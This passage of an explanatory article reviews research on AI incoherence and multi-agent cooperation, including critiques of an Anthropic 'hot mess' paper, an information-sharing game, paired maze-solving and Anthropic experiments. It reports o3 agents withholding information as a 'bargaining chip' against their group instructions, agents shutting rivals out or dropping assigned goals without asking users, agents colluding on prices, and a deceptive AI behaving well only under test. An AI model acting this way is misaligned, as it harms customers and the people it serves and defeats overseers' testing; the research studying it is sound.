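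By contrast, when the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets on GPQA, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. So unusually long reasoning may be a symptom of confusion rather than its cause. MAKER, the system that solved the million-move puzzle, discarded long responses for a similar reason, but doing so in the GPQA test would hardly have improved accuracy.

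The effect of model size on incoherence depended on how hard the questions were. The researchers compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, and grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but equally or slightly more incoherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups, while variance fell much more slowly on hard questions than on easy ones.

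Faulty answer keys might explain part of the result for easy questions. If a key is wrong, a good model will keep giving the correct answer and being marked wrong, which counts as bias. As models improved, such questions would make up a larger share of the remaining errors. Hägele and colleagues assumed that the keys contained no mistakes.

They also trained small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The larger models ended closer to the lowest point, but a larger share of their remaining error was variance. The researchers conclude that these models learned the right target faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

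The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As the formula predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias did not change. Here, adding copies clearly made the system more consistent. Averaging works for answers but not for most actions, since a company can't let 32 agents each send a payment and then take the average.

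### What the critics dispute

In *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* (2026), the forum writer RobertM accepts the result about longer reasoning but rejects the conclusions about larger models. In most comparisons, the incoherence of errors fell or stayed the same as models got larger. For example, when Hägele and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 3 models, incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group.

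RobertM also objects to taking reassurance from a ratio. A superhuman system with very little variance and even less bias would count as highly "incoherent" even though it almost never failed. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. A commenter added that the best strategy in some games is to act randomly, which the measure could also treat as incoherence.

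One of the researchers conceded in the discussion that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" instead. The revised summary by Hägele and colleagues calls the relationship between a model's intelligence and its incoherence "inconsistent".

Sohl-Dickstein defended the rest in his reply, pointing out that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three main comparisons. Those two were the opinion survey and the small models trained on the mathematical function. But the third, the only one that measured language models, had mixed results, so RobertM has the better case about size.

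They also disagree about what the measure would show for an AI with a hidden goal. Sohl-Dickstein argues that such an AI would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted, which would appear as bias. RobertM replies that a deceptive AI would behave well during tests, so its measured errors could look harmless and incoherent. Both can be right, because the measure can detect a consistent wrong goal only if the AI acts on it during the tests. The experiments are therefore better evidence about consistency than about goal stability.

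*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result about longer reasoning. A short argument may justify only one or two of the options, while a long one can make a plausible case for several. Longer answers would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them. This objection to the proposed cause is reasonable, but the correlation would still be useful as a warning sign. The objection is also harder to apply to SWE-bench, where the model writes code instead of choosing from a list.

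### When helping is free

A model that is consistent alone may still work badly with others. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this with a game in which agents lose nothing by cooperating. Ten copies of one model hold different pieces of information. Each copy always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces. In every round, an agent can ask for pieces, send copies of its own and submit finished tasks, any number of times. Each agent's instructions are to maximise the group's total revenue. However, the game credits an agent only with the tasks it submits, so it gains nothing for itself by helping others.

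A simple program achieves a perfect score of 204 tasks in 20 rounds by always asking, always sharing and submitting immediately. The table shows how much of that score six of the eight tested models achieved. To find out why groups fell short, the researchers also ran versions in which software sent all the necessary requests or answered every request.

| Model | Ten agents | Ten agents, automatic requests | Ten agents, automatic replies | Twenty agents |
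|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% | 27% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 7% |

OpenAI's o3 is more capable than o3-mini but did only a third as well in the game. Its agents nearly matched the perfect score when software answered every request, so they understood the game. When the agents had to share information themselves, they often withheld it. About 39% of o3's private notes mentioned withholding or bargaining, such as a plan to use one piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes.

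The explanation for o3-mini is less clear. Automatic requests should have made the game easier, but they cut its score from 50% to 17%. The large number of requests may have changed the agents' behavior, so the lower score doesn't prove they were unwilling to share in the ordinary game.

Across the eight models, Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between general capability and the group's score (r = 0.16). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The comparison between o3 and o3-mini shows that a more capable model can cooperate less, but it doesn't show that capability generally makes no difference.

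Small changes to the game often helped a lot. Paying the sender a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. Spelling out the best policy (ask for what you need, send what others request, submit immediately) raised o3's output by 83% and doubled GPT-5 mini's. Hiding the other agents' earnings more than doubled GPT-4.1 mini's very low output but reduced Sonnet 4's by 15%. Even with these changes, no model reached a perfect score.

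The researchers also doubled the group to 20 agents. Measured against perfect play, as in the table, most models lost only a few percentage points. The researchers report a collapse in efficiency, for example from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but these two figures measure different things. The first is the share of ready tasks that the agents submitted. The second, like every other model's 20-agent figure, matches the group's total output divided by the theoretical maximum of 400.

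Doubling the group from ten agents to 20 raised the number of pairs from 45 to 190, but total output still rose by 54% to 129% for seven of the eight models. The eighth, DeepSeek-R1, completed about as many tasks with 20 agents as with ten, although its results varied widely between runs. In this game, the choice of model and the incentives mattered much more than the increase in possible interactions.

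### Half a map each

More capable models generally did cooperate better in another experiment. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on finding a route through small mazes. In the paired version, two agents each saw a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move. In the solo version, one agent received both maps.

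This comes close to a direct test of adding one component, because the model, the maze and the information stay the same. Almost every model did worse paired with a copy of itself than alone. Larger models and those that reason before answering usually lost less, though Grok 3, for example, did worse than the smaller Grok 3 mini. Small models trained to imitate larger ones (distilled models) tended to lose the most.

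Many of the failures began with a misunderstanding. In one maze, a copy of Grok 3 gave positions as row then column without specifying the order, while its partner put the column first. The row and column numbers were equal at the start and also at the goal, so the agents didn't detect the mismatch at first.

In these mazes, o3 was among the best collaborators. Two copies scored 0.88, where 1 means reaching the goal, while two copies of GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39. o3 did poorly in the information game, and incentives probably explain much of the difference. An agent in the maze can't succeed unless its partner does too, but in the information game each agent has its own tasks and earnings. As models become more capable, their ability to cooperate seems to improve more dependably than their tendency to cooperate.

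A strong partner helped a weak one, but which one went first made a large difference. The pair of o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 went first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When the weaker model began, o3 tended to copy its vague style instead of setting out the whole map.

Davidson and colleagues then let o3 write only the opening message before replacing o3 with a second copy of the weaker model. That message greatly improved the weaker pair's results, apparently because it established a clear way to describe the maze. When o3 was brought in later, it helped less the longer the two weaker agents had talked. Adding a more capable component may therefore help more at the start of a task than later.

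### Conflicting goals and scattered facts

The models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, but Anthropic's experiments from August 2026 include newer ones. In one experiment, three copies of a model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language. They could not all carry out their instructions, and at first none of them knew about the others.

All the models tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs still ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent shutting the others out or reached no settlement within the four hours allowed. Even so, Mythos agents often shut the others out before making peace.

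The truces improved agreement but reduced goal stability, because agents had to stop pursuing the goals in their instructions. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up their assignments. Most users would probably prefer this to endless conflict, but they might not want agents to settle the matter without asking them. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents did ask for a person to intervene.

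Agents can also cooperate when they should compete. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell identical goods and told each to maximise its own profit. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without direct communication, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Such a market is stable, but customers pay higher prices.

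Newer models are better at handling an unreliable source. In another test, an agent made decisions based on reports from four scripted informants, one of whom sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

Groups have the opposite problem when one member knows something important that the others don't. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and the facts showing the other was better were scattered among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time in 400 runs. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Making agents more trusting in general might help them listen to a lone dissenter, but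 it would also make them easier to deceive.

A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Dividing the facts among four agents made even the best model less reliable, as the 45% threshold for single-agent success would predict. The gap between one agent and four was far smaller for Mythos 5 than for the other models, but Anthropic tested only groups of four, so the test doesn't show whether the gap would widen in larger groups.
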